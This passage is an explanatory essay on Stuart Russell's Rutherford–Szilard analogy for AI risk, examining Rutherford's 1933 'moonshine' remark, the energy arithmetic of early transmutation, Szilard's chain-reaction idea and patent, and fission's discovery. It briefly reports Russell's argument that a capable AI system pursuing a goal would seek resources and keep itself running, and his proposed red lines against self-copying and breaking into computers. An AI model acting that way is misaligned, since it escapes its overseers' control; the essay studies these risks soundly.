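# Rutherford, Szilard and the argument that unforeseeable breakthroughs justify concern about AI now

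## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The Rutherford–Szilard argument is a historical analogy used in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the prospect of getting power out of atoms as "moonshine". By the usual account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out the next day how it could be done in principle. Since 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell has cited this episode in reply to people who are reassured by the weaknesses of present AI techniques. He thinks those techniques may well be inadequate, but that this is little assurance because the missing idea could arrive without warning.

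Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use, according to his publisher. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said he had worked in the field for over 40 years and had recently been researching the problem of control, or how people can permanently keep power over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He has also worked for the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests, according to *Human Compatible*, Human Journey's web page about his best-known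 popular book.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", in which he and Norvig raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he had come to think the question possibly the most important one facing humanity. The book also has his fullest telling of the 1933 story. Physicists had long known that atomic nuclei store immense energy, but most of them thought nobody could tap it. Rutherford, who had said so several times before, repeated this view at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester, and the *Times* reported his speech the next morning. Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read the report over breakfast at his London hotel. He went for a walk and came up with the neutron-induced chain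 reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) that set off at least one more. In Russell's words, the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved" in less than a day. Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year, and France issued the first patent for a nuclear weapon in 1939.

### What the analogy is about

On the AI side of the analogy, the breakthrough that people doubt is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, the transcript of his opening statement to the same Senate hearing, sets a higher bar, defining AGI as machines that equal or surpass human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". Superintelligence is AI that goes further and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Writers do not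 always distinguish the two. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book for *Physics Today*, uses "superintelligence" for any technology that would surpass human intellectual capabilities.

Current methods are the techniques behind today's leading AI systems. Companies train large neural networks on data and by reinforcement (reward for good results), and improve them mainly by adding computation, data and engineering. Paradigm scepticism is the view that these methods will not lead to AGI without at least one new idea. That idea would be a breakthrough, meaning that it would make possible something known methods could not do, as Szilard's idea seemed to do for atomic energy.

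People often conclude from paradigm scepticism that, because AGI needs an idea nobody has yet, nobody need worry about it for a long time. Russell accepts the premise but rejects the inference. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers in July 2024, Russell (2024) disagreed with his co-author Norvig, who thinks the field already has the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had the template of the aeroplane. Russell thought that AI was still "missing many basic concepts". He thought that large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, might be a detour, and that making them bigger was not the answer. His argument for concern therefore does not depend on current methods succeeding.

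The argument that AI is no cause for concern yet because it still needs a breakthrough works only if the breakthrough is far away or people would see it coming in good time. The leading experts in the field are the natural people to vouch for either assumption. But in 1933 Rutherford, the foremost authority on the nucleus, failed to foresee an idea that Szilard had the next day. A consensus among AI researchers that no such idea is near is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This gives no positive reason to expect the idea soon, and Russell has mostly been careful to say so.

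### The story in Russell's hands, 2014 to 2026

Russell first used the story against AI sceptics in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists answer one another's essays. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), which compared the fear of superintelligent machines to a religion, with a coming threshold in place of the end of days. Lanier also argued that because researchers do not know how far off the goal is or what obstacles stand in the way, they cannot conclude from the speed of progress that they will reach it soon. Russell's reply uses much the same ignorance to argue for concern now.

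Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, opens with Szilard's memory of the night in 1939 when he used neutrons to demonstrate fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, in uranium. Szilard went home with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell then goes back to 1933 and compares the two dates, citing the historian Richard Rhodes for the day of Szilard's idea. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had written of centuries in the same discussion, and Russell answers that the gap between an authority declaring something impossible and the insight that proves the authority wrong may sometimes be a matter of hours. He offers one case and makes no claim about how common such cases are.

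Immediately after the story, he writes that none of this proves that AI will end the world, any more than it proves that gray goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines) or strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind) will. He adds that nobody needs a proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". The probability can therefore be very low, but the argument must still be convincing, and he concedes that many arguments for alarm are not. His examples include crude extrapolations of Moore's law, the long-run trend of growing computer power, and tales of machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil.

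The argument Russell does find convincing does not depend on Rutherford or Szilard. A system that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a goal will do damage if the goal does not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Almost any goal also gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources. If the system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining n − k to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Russell compares the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In this part of the essay, Russell argues that superintelligence would be dangerous. The nuclear story bears only on whether and when such a system might arrive, so a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

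In 2014 he asked the field to change its goal from building intelligence as such to building intelligence provably aligned with human values. He pointed out that fusion researchers already treat containment as an ordinary part of their subject. He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected.

Russell told the story again in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and published in *MIT Technology Review* in November 2016. They were answering Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had polled colleagues and concluded that few of them saw a threat. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and just over two thirds, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years". Russell and Dafoe objected that a distant date is no reason to ignore a risk, since by that reasoning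 people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that earlier figures who warned about AI, such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, had never claimed that superintelligence was imminent.

In this article, Dafoe and Russell discuss the 1933 story alongside the Chernobyl reactor accident. They argue that Chernobyl shows it may be unwise to call a powerful technology free of risk, and that the Rutherford story shows it may be unwise to say such a technology will never come. They conclude that it is "better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it". They also extend the timeline slightly beyond Russell's 2014 account, adding that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

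Russell tells the story in the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, just after asking whether rapid progress means that machines are about to overtake people. He answers no, because several breakthroughs have to happen first, but he uses the story to show how hard scientific breakthroughs are to predict. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake". He accuses parts of the AI community of a kind of denialism and compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring the passengers that the fuel will run out in time. He then says that success in AI is not certain, and that he thinks it "quite unlikely" in the next few years, but that it still seems prudent to prepare.

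Russell published that sentence in 2019 and kept it in the book's 2023 reissue, which added an afterword. His looser guesses are consistent with that sentence. Dihal retells an episode from the book in which Russell estimated off the record, at a World Economic Forum meeting, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, a newspaper had printed the remark beside pictures of Terminator robots.

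Since then other writers have repeated the anecdote, while Russell has also used other examples. In his 2024 talk he argued for planning ahead without mentioning 1933, and took his comparisons from aviation. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he used Chernobyl again as his nuclear example, and doubted that anything short of a disaster on that scale would move world leaders to act on AI safety. The wider public debate has also drawn on later nuclear history. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, published in The Nation in autumn 2026, makes its comparison with the years after Hiroshima, when scientists called for international control of a weapon that already existed. This differs from Russell's argument because the physics was by then known to work, whereas in 1933 nobody knew whether it would.

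### Three claims in one story

Russell's moral, that people should not bet against human ingenuity, runs together three claims that different evidence would confirm or refute.

The possibility claim is that an expert's dismissal does not show a technology to be impossible or remote. Russell argued for it at greater length in the sixth chapter of his book, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes extensively. He was responding to a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's future, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He complained that the report gave no evidence, and wondered what evidence there could be that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. One sound historical case refutes anyone who treats an expert's dismissal as proof. Whether Rutherford's dismissal is such a case depends on whether he dismissed the very thing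 that Szilard then found, or something narrower. Refuting someone who treats a dismissal as good evidence, short of proof, takes a base rate for how often, and how soon, the dismissed thing came about over a whole class of similar dismissals.

By 2024 Russell believed that almost no one in his audience's circle still thought AI beyond human capabilities was impossible, though he allowed that they might disagree about when it would arrive. If he is right, the part of the possibility claim still in dispute is whether such AI is "remote".

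The warning claim is that the decisive idea may arrive with little or no notice. Human Journey's summary of the book treats this and the possibility claim as one lesson, but either could hold alone. A technology that experts wrongly call impossible might still take decades of visible work. To test the warning claim, a historian would ask what Szilard's contemporaries knew in 1933, how close others were to the same idea, and whether an attentive observer could have seen it coming. The answer also depends on whether "essentially solved" refers to a concept or to working technology. In Russell's own tellings one day separates the speech from the idea, but about five and a half years separate the idea from Szilard's demonstration with uranium in March 1939. For AI, the matching evidence would be the time between past ideas in the field and the systems engineers built on them, and whether specialists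 recognised those ideas when they appeared.

Russell's reasoning for the action claim, that preparation should begin before the breakthrough is in sight, comes in the same sixth chapter and involves no physicists at all. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had likened worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how much time a defence needs. The reasoning has a simple form. Suppose that a clear sign of the breakthrough appears at time s, that dangerous systems arrive at time t, and that adequate preparation takes L years. Waiting for the sign is then safe only if

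t − s ≥ L.

The warning claim suggests that the left side could be small, and the asteroid example suggests that nobody knows how large the right side is. Testing the action claim would require estimates of both, and evidence that work done before the breakthrough would still be useful for whatever system resulted. The asteroid comparison doesn't address this last requirement, since astronomers who had found an asteroid would know what they had to deflect.

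The comparison also treats a future AI breakthrough as certain, when it has only some probability. How bad the consequences might be does not settle what that probability is. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in Homeland Security Newswire in September 2026, makes this objection and cites a nuclear precedent. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked through the physics and found that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. On this view, the right response to a frightening possibility is to investigate capability, likelihood and consequence separately before deciding on policy.

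How much evidence the action claim needs depends on the action. Russell ends his sixth chapter with a joke by Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary problems. Dihal, who counts herself a sceptic, agrees, provided the emphasis is on "a few". By 2024 Russell was asking for much more. He wanted developers to have to prove before release that their systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. A small chance of an unannounced breakthrough might be reason enough to pay for some research. Russell would need either a higher probability or separate evidence about the systems already on sale to justify holding back a finished product until its makers can produce such a proof.

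## Was Rutherford wrong?

The sentence people quote from Rutherford's long lecture comes from a newspaper's summary of it, and the lines they usually leave out are about one particular method of releasing energy.

### What he told the British Association

Rutherford was speaking in Leicester to Section A of the British Association, its section for mathematics and physics. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report signed A. F. in *Nature* five days later, he opened a discussion on turning one element into another and reviewed 25 years of work on the subject. He had opened a similar discussion there in 1907, when the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin did not accept his evidence for transmutation. Several Cambridge colleagues spoke after him in 1933, including John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had built the accelerator that his warning seems to have been about.

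Cartwright (2024), in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*, gives the passage that *The Times* printed the next morning. Rutherford was talking about firing protons (hydrogen nuclei) at other nuclei. He accepted that "we might in these processes obtain very much more energy than the proton supplied", but said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He called it a poor and inefficient method, and added that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), on the physics blog Backreaction, includes another sentence from *The Times*, in which he said the subject was still scientifically interesting because it gave insight into atoms.

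The popular quotation usually keeps only the clause about moonshine and puts it into the present tense, as if it were a transcript. Even the version in *The Times* is a journalist's rendering in reported speech. Without the earlier sentences, a judgment about proton beams reads as a judgment about atomic energy in general. Later writers are not solely to blame, because the last clause in *The Times* is not limited to protons. The version in *Nature* isn't either. Its reporter described a "timely word of warning" to people who look for power in atomic transmutations and called such expectations "the merest moonshine". That warning comes straight after a passage about intense streams of particles at low voltages, which suggests that Rutherford had accelerators in mind.

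Other newspapers made the remark stronger. A Press Association cable from London, printed in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), had Rutherford saying that hopes of releasing nature's energy by splitting the atom had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran the same cable under the words "A theory exploded", and the Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) ran it under "Scientists' hopes blasted". The cable also has him saying that the atom could be split into at least eighty constituents. This is probably a garbled version of his remark that chemists had found eighty-odd elements, so the cable is poor evidence of his wording.

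The *Calgary Daily Herald* printed a milder version on 7 October. According to the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, the newspaper reported Rutherford as saying that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, "but there is no indication of it yet". If he did say this, he was describing the evidence in 1933 and leaving the future open. The *Herald* nevertheless headlined its article "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible".

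### The energy balance

Cockcroft and Walton first split lithium on 14 April 1932, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which Rutherford directed. They began with a proton beam of 280,000 electronvolts, according to CERN Courier, and later split lithium with beams below 150,000. (A proton gains one electronvolt when it moves through a drop of one volt.) They sat in a lead-lined hut and counted by hand the flashes that the fragments made on a screen.

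In the reaction they were watching, a proton enters a lithium-7 nucleus, and the combined nucleus splits into two helium nuclei, also called alpha particles. The energy comes from a small loss of mass. A lithium-7 atom and a hydrogen atom together have a mass of 8.0238 atomic units, and two helium atoms have a mass of 8.0052. The missing 0.0186 units, at about 931 million electronvolts (MeV) per unit, are equivalent to roughly 17 MeV. A proton that arrived with 0.28 MeV therefore released about 60 times the energy it brought.

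This was the figure that excited the press. The New York Times' *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) may owe its 60 per cent to a misunderstanding of that 60-fold ratio. The next line of the headline gave the catch, which was that the two scientists succeeded only once in every 10 million tries. To find out whether the method could produce power, one has to count the protons that missed as well:

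G = Y × Q ÷ E

Here Y is the yield (the fraction of protons that split a nucleus), Q is the energy released by each split, E is the energy of each proton, and G is the energy released per unit of beam energy. If one proton in 100 million splits a nucleus at 0.5 MeV, G is 10⁻⁸ × 17 ÷ 0.5, or about 3 parts in 10 million. With the newspaper's yield of one in 10 million and a beam of 0.28 MeV, G is about 6 parts in a million.

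At 0.5 MeV, about one proton in 30 would have to cause a reaction for the reactions to release as much energy as the beam carried. In the first example the yield is too low by a factor of about three million. A power station would need an even higher yield, because it would lose energy in running the accelerator and in turning heat into electricity. Each reaction releases far more energy than the proton that caused it carried, but all the reactions together release far less than the beam carried, which is what Rutherford meant by "on the average".

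Better engineering could not close a gap of this size, because most of the waste happens inside the target. A nucleus is about 10,000 times narrower than its atom, based on figures in Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, so it fills only about one part in 100 million of the atom's cross-section. Its positive charge also repels the proton. Quantum mechanics allows a slow proton to get through this barrier occasionally, as Rutherford told the Leicester audience, but most do not. Each proton also loses energy to the electrons of the atoms it passes, and soon becomes too slow to have any real chance of getting through. Raising the voltage gets more protons through the barrier, but each one then takes more energy to accelerate.

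Rutherford knew these experiments at first hand. He and Oliphant followed up Cockcroft and Walton's work with their own experiments, reported in *Experiments on the transmutation of elements by protons* (1933). Backreaction calls Rutherford's remark "perfectly reasonable" in context, and compares the proton method to producing antimatter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to fuel an engine.

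James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron at the Cavendish in 1932 changed part of the calculation. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. *A Historical Note about how the Property was Discovered that Hydrogenated Substances Increase the Radioactivity Induced by Neutrons* reports that Norman Feather, another Cavendish physicist, recorded 130 collisions between neutrons and nitrogen nuclei, about 30 of which broke up the nucleus. With alpha particles, the two bounced apart in all but about one in 1,000 collisions. Rutherford announced Feather's discovery to the Royal Society in March 1932.

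Making neutrons took a great deal of energy, however. Physicists produced them by bombarding beryllium with alpha particles, and it took about 100,000 alpha particles to produce one neutron. An alpha particle from a typical radioactive source carries about 5 MeV, so each neutron required about 500,000 MeV. No single nuclear reaction releases anything close to that, so the process would have used more energy than it released even if every neutron had caused a reaction. It could produce a net gain only if the reactions supplied their own neutrons, which was the idea Szilard had the next day. In the *Nature* report, Rutherford predicted that the neutron would prove a very powerful weapon of research, but the report does not connect it with power generation.

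### Did he believe it?

The historian of science John Jenkin offers a different explanation in a 2011 paper in *Physics in Perspective*, *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"*. He thinks Rutherford knew that people might one day find a way to use nuclear energy, most probably with neutrons. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later negative statements about atomic energy followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon and a new war. If so, the Leicester speech was not a sincere forecast.

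There is good evidence that Rutherford understood how much energy atoms held and how dangerous its release could be. *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh, 2012) describes how he and the chemist Frederick Soddy were already writing in 1903 about an "atomic energy" in all atoms, not only radioactive ones. In 1920 Rutherford predicted a neutral particle like the neutron, which would enter atoms easily. According to Science News, he remarked during the First World War that a pound of radium held as much energy as 100 million pounds of coal. He added that he was not eager for anyone to learn how to speed up the release of that energy before the world had learned to live without war.

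So Rutherford had the knowledge and the motive that Jenkin's theory requires, but it is harder to show that he acted on them. He was sceptical in public ten years before Leicester. In a 1923 newspaper interview, reprinted in the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923), he doubted whether people could tame the atom. The reason given was physical. Uranium and thorium gave off energy on their own, but the other elements had reached a final state of equilibrium and could not be made to work.

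Jenkin could count this as an early example of the same caution, but it is at least as easy to read as a sincere opinion, because Rutherford's reason for doubt changed when the evidence did. In 1932 the lithium experiment showed that a stable element could release a great deal of energy after all. By 1933 Rutherford had accepted this and objected instead that the process used too much energy. People who hold a view for the reasons they state tend to revise those reasons in this way, though someone looking for excuses might have done the same.

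There are other reasons to doubt the theory. The energy balance, which any competent physicist could have worked out, was enough to justify Rutherford's warning without any hidden purpose. Hiding the neutron would also have been odd, since he had predicted it in a public lecture and told the Leicester audience how powerful it would be in research. His laboratory published its results throughout. He may have expected the public to draw the wrong conclusions and other physicists the right ones, but physicists were the people most likely to build a weapon.

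One reader of the Backreaction post objected that most scientists are too ambitious to suppress a huge discovery out of such worries, but allowed that Rutherford might have been an exception. The objection is weak because Jenkin's argument requires only that Rutherford talked down what might follow from a discovery, not that he suppressed one. Whether he privately warned officials would be much stronger evidence either way, since he would have had no reason to calm the public in private, but neither Backreaction nor Science News mentions such a warning.

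Science News suggests a simpler explanation. By the 1930s Rutherford knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would allow a rapid and vast release of atomic energy. He knew of no such supply, so he thought the prospects for useful amounts of energy did "not look very promising". On this account he could fear the weapon and still sincerely doubt that anyone knew how to make it. This fits the arithmetic, his wartime remark and the milder Calgary wording, and does not require that he deliberately misled anyone. It is the most plausible explanation, though his fears may still have made him readier to sound dismissive.

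### The method and the goal

Rutherford was right that firing protons at lithium was a hopeless way to produce power in 1933, and nobody has made it practical since. But the last clause in *The Times* was wrong as a statement about the goal of getting power from atoms. Cartwright recounts that the first reactor, the Chicago Pile, went critical in December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech, and its energy came from the transformation of atoms. It is uncertain whether Rutherford meant the clause as broadly as it reads. If he meant only that no known process would work, he was right about both the method and the goal, and his fault was careless phrasing that invited a broader reading.

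If Rutherford did mean the goal, the case is as strong as Russell presents it. The leading authority on the nucleus sincerely judged that something was out of reach and was wrong within a decade, which would be enough to support the possibility claim.

If Jenkin is right, the possibility claim still holds, but for a different reason: experts do not always say in public what they think. Russell would lose his example of a great scientist who could not imagine the breakthrough. Anyone who wanted to know how far off atomic energy was would have needed to ask Rutherford in private, and a survey of AI researchers' public statements would be open to the same doubt.

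Rutherford was probably judging only the methods known at the time, which makes the story less dramatic but closer to the argument about AI. Paradigm sceptics judge current methods much as he judged proton beams. If so, his judgment was correct, but his audience still learned very little from it about when somebody would find another way. Russell already grants the sceptics' judgment of current methods, so his argument doesn't require Rutherford to have been wrong.

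On this reading, the story is no evidence that experts are poor judges of the methods they know best. Rutherford's verdict on the narrow technical question has held up, so someone who cites him to suggest that the sceptics are probably wrong about large language models has the comparison backwards. He lacked a way to produce neutrons using little energy. He seems to have known that this was what he needed, which is much more than people usually credit him with, but he could not tell from this how soon someone would find it.

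## Did the breakthrough really come overnight?

Rutherford had no way to produce neutrons without using a lot of energy. At most a few weeks after the Leicester speech, Szilard thought of letting the reactions supply their own neutrons. But he knew of no element that would behave as the idea required, and he searched for one without success for the next five years. Chemists in Germany then made the idea usable by discovering nuclear fission, which they had not been looking for.

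### What Szilard thought of, and when

Szilard had not worked in nuclear physics before 1933, and after he reached London he was tempted to switch to biology. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript of recorded talks, Szilard (1968) recalled that he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* in 1932. Wells imagined a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. The book impressed Szilard, but he took it as fiction and did not ask himself whether such things could happen.

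Then Szilard read the newspaper reports of Rutherford's speech, which he remembered as dismissing the idea of industrial-scale atomic energy. While he was crossing Southampton Row, it occurred to him that an element that gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. He admitted that he did not see at that moment how to find such an element, or what experiments he would need.

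Szilard was answering the broad version of Rutherford's remark, which was about the goal of atomic power and not just proton beams. An editors' note in Szilard's memoir quotes an even broader version from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, in which Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy commercially that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". If Eve's wording is accurate, it counts against the charitable reading that Rutherford was judging only the methods of 1933.

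Szilard told the story more than once, and the dates differ. His memoir places the idea only "about the time of" the September meeting. Atomic Archive quotes another recollection that puts it in October 1933, while OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government account, gives September. In her BBC talk *A Point of View*, the historian Lisa Jardine compared a version in which he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read *The Times*, with one in which he fretted in his hotel room for weeks and had it in early October. She preferred October, partly because he said a heavy cold had kept him from the lecture, but she called this surmise. The place is also uncertain. UC San Diego Library's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts the crossing at High Holborn but gives the exact spot as unknown, while other accounts put it several streets north, at Russell Square.

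If Jardine is right, Russell's "less than a day" becomes about three weeks, which is still very fast. The larger problem is that Szilard was thinking about atomic energy because Rutherford had dismissed it. Szilard's friend, the physicist Edward Teller, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the dismissal annoyed Szilard so much that he took out a patent. The short gap therefore shows how quickly one provoked man came up with a reply. To learn how fast breakthroughs usually follow dismissals, a historian would have to measure the gap after every dismissal, including those that provoked nobody. If measured from Rutherford's sceptical newspaper interview of 1923, the gap is ten years.

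### From one neutron to half a kilogram

Suppose that each reaction releases enough neutrons to cause, on average, k further reactions. One neutron then leads to

N = kⁿ

reactions in the nth round. If k is less than 1, the chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate, as in a working reactor. If k is greater than 1, it grows, and the growth soon becomes enormous. With k = 2, ten rounds of doubling give about a thousand reactions and twenty give about a million. Eighty give about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium in the first bomb used in war.

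Teller also counted doublings in his interview but stopped at fifty, which he said would be enough to turn most of a lump of material into explosive. Fifty doublings in fact account for less than a millionth of a gram. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), describes the task as scaling up a single fission by more than 20 powers of ten.

This growth solves the problem that made Rutherford's energy sources hopeless. Making a neutron by the beryllium method took about 500,000 MeV. One uranium fission releases about 200 MeV, so a neutron that caused a single fission would return almost none of the energy used to make it. If the neutron started a doubling chain, then by the eleventh doubling the reactions would have released more energy than it took to make the neutron.

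The remaining difficulty is making k large enough. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and some nuclei absorb neutrons without releasing any. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons, which is why Szilard specified a sufficiently large mass. But no lump is large enough unless the reaction releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and in 1933 nobody knew of a reaction that did.

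### The 1934 patent

Russell describes Szilard's secret 1934 patent as a patent for a reactor. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through it line by line on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it definitely did not describe a bomb and did not really describe a reactor either. Szilard filed the first version in June 1934 and the complete one in April 1935. He assigned it to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret, and the public did not see it until 1949.

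Szilard's main example was a chain in which two kinds of particle take turns:

carbon-12 + dineutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + dineutron

A dineutron is two neutrons stuck together. Nobody had yet seen one, and Wellerstein notes that physicists reported the first only in 2012. It is also unstable, so it could not have carried Szilard's chain reaction. Even a stable dineutron would not have made the chain grow. The two reactions together use up one dineutron and make one, so k is at most 1, and any loss would end the chain. Wellerstein calculates that each pair of reactions would release about 3.3 MeV, which is hundreds of thousands of times the energy from a molecule of TNT but far less than fission releases.

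Szilard also proposed a chain reaction that could grow, in which beryllium-9 absorbs one neutron and emits two, becoming beryllium-8. But this reaction uses up 1.67 MeV, so a neutron needs at least that much energy to cause it, and the two emitted neutrons share what is left. Within a few rounds, the neutrons would be too slow to cause more reactions.

Beryllium was Szilard's best candidate for a chain reaction because of a small error in the published atomic masses. According to those masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and nobody could explain why it did not do so by itself. Szilard thought a passing neutron might be enough to set it off. The physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong. Beryllium-9 is lighter than those three pieces by about one part in 5,000 of its own mass, which makes it stable.

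Szilard wrote in the patent that he could make the scheme work if he knew which elements gave out more than one neutron for each they absorbed, but he had no evidence that any did. He then went straight on to design a power plant with a neutron source, a heat exchanger and a turbine. In the complete version he even insisted that a chain reaction needed two kinds of neutron, and introduced a "tetraneutron" made of four neutrons. Wellerstein points out that no chain reaction needs a second kind.

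An application that Szilard had filed earlier, in March 1934, came closer. In it he said that ordinary neutrons alone could sustain a chain reaction only in a "metastable" element, one heavy enough to release energy by breaking apart, and he gave uranium and thorium as examples. He was right about uranium, but Wellerstein thinks his reasoning was wrong. Szilard picked the two elements because they give off alpha particles, and plenty of elements that do so cannot sustain a chain reaction. He also expected a neutron to make the nucleus radioactive and did not imagine that it would split. The secret patent omits this passage and mentions uranium only as a possible source of X-rays.

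A reader signing as Gene objected under Wellerstein's post. He said that dineutrons were a serious idea, which Rutherford had proposed in 1920 in the same talk as the neutron. He blamed the beryllium error on the physicists who had measured the masses. He pointed out that Szilard had named three candidate elements, beryllium, bromine and uranium, and that one of them was correct. Szilard had also written in the patent that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness, which Gene considered a description of a bomb. Gene thought much of the apparent confusion was good patent practice, because inventors word their claims broadly so that rivals can't get around them.

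Wellerstein replied that Gene was picking out the correct parts and matching them to what physicists learned later. Szilard could not have known he had a bomb without knowing whether his reactions released energy, and did so fast enough, before the device flew apart. Wellerstein and Gene also disagreed about who had cut the uranium passage. Gene had asked the British government for the official file on the patent years earlier, but it could not find the file.

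Gene makes a good case that Szilard was a better physicist than the patent suggests, and that his mistakes were reasonable ones in 1934. But neither man disputes that Szilard had listed uranium without testing it. He did not have a working method the morning after Rutherford's speech, or at any time in the next five years. Russell's phrase "essentially solved" is too strong for 1933. Szilard had worked out what property an element would need, which was a great advance, but he had no way of telling whether such an element existed.

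Gene also thought that other physicists rejected the idea without reading the details, because they believed atomic energy was impossible. Szilard's memoir partly supports this. He could not interest the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and Blackett told him that such fantastic ideas would have no luck in England. But the chemist Michael Polanyi thought that someone ought to do the experiment. Szilard wanted about £2,000 to have an assistant test all 92 known elements one by one. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money but failed.

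### The discovery nobody expected

Szilard kept looking with the means he had. In the summer of 1934 he borrowed radium from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. He and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist there, showed that the radium's gamma rays could knock neutrons out of beryllium. He gave up on beryllium as a fuel but kept searching. In 1938 he spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, studying indium, because neutrons turned it into more radioactive forms than he could account for. He found an ordinary explanation and gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

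That same month the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei break in two when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard the news in early January from his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton. He saw at once that the fragments would have more neutrons than they could hold and should release some. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

Fission had been happening in laboratories for more than four years before Hahn's result. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and mistaken the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Fermi received a Nobel Prize in 1938 partly for this supposed discovery. Ord notes that the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, the first physicists to hear of Hahn's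 result, worked out the basic theory within weeks.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace that so many able physicists missed fission because they expected a nuclear reaction to add or remove a proton or a neutron. They had no reason to expect the whole nucleus to rupture, so they interpreted their results as the kinds of reaction they already knew. Grace was preparing a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the study as a check on whether Szilard really had predicted nuclear weapons years ahead.

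Gene thinks Szilard could have found the answer himself. Szilard was looking for emitted neutrons, and uranium would have shown them, but he trusted Fermi's account of how uranium behaved and never tested it. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad he had not started his search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first. If a test in 1934 would have worked, fission could have been discovered four years earlier, and no one at the time could have predicted the year.

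### Which step was hard to foresee

Ord lists what a country needed to build an atomic bomb: the basic concepts of fission and the chain reaction, a major political commitment, and a long development programme. He grades each by how long it took and how many national programmes failed at it. He also distinguishes work that depended on insight, where a few talented people could make sudden progress, from what he calls grind, which needed money and labour.

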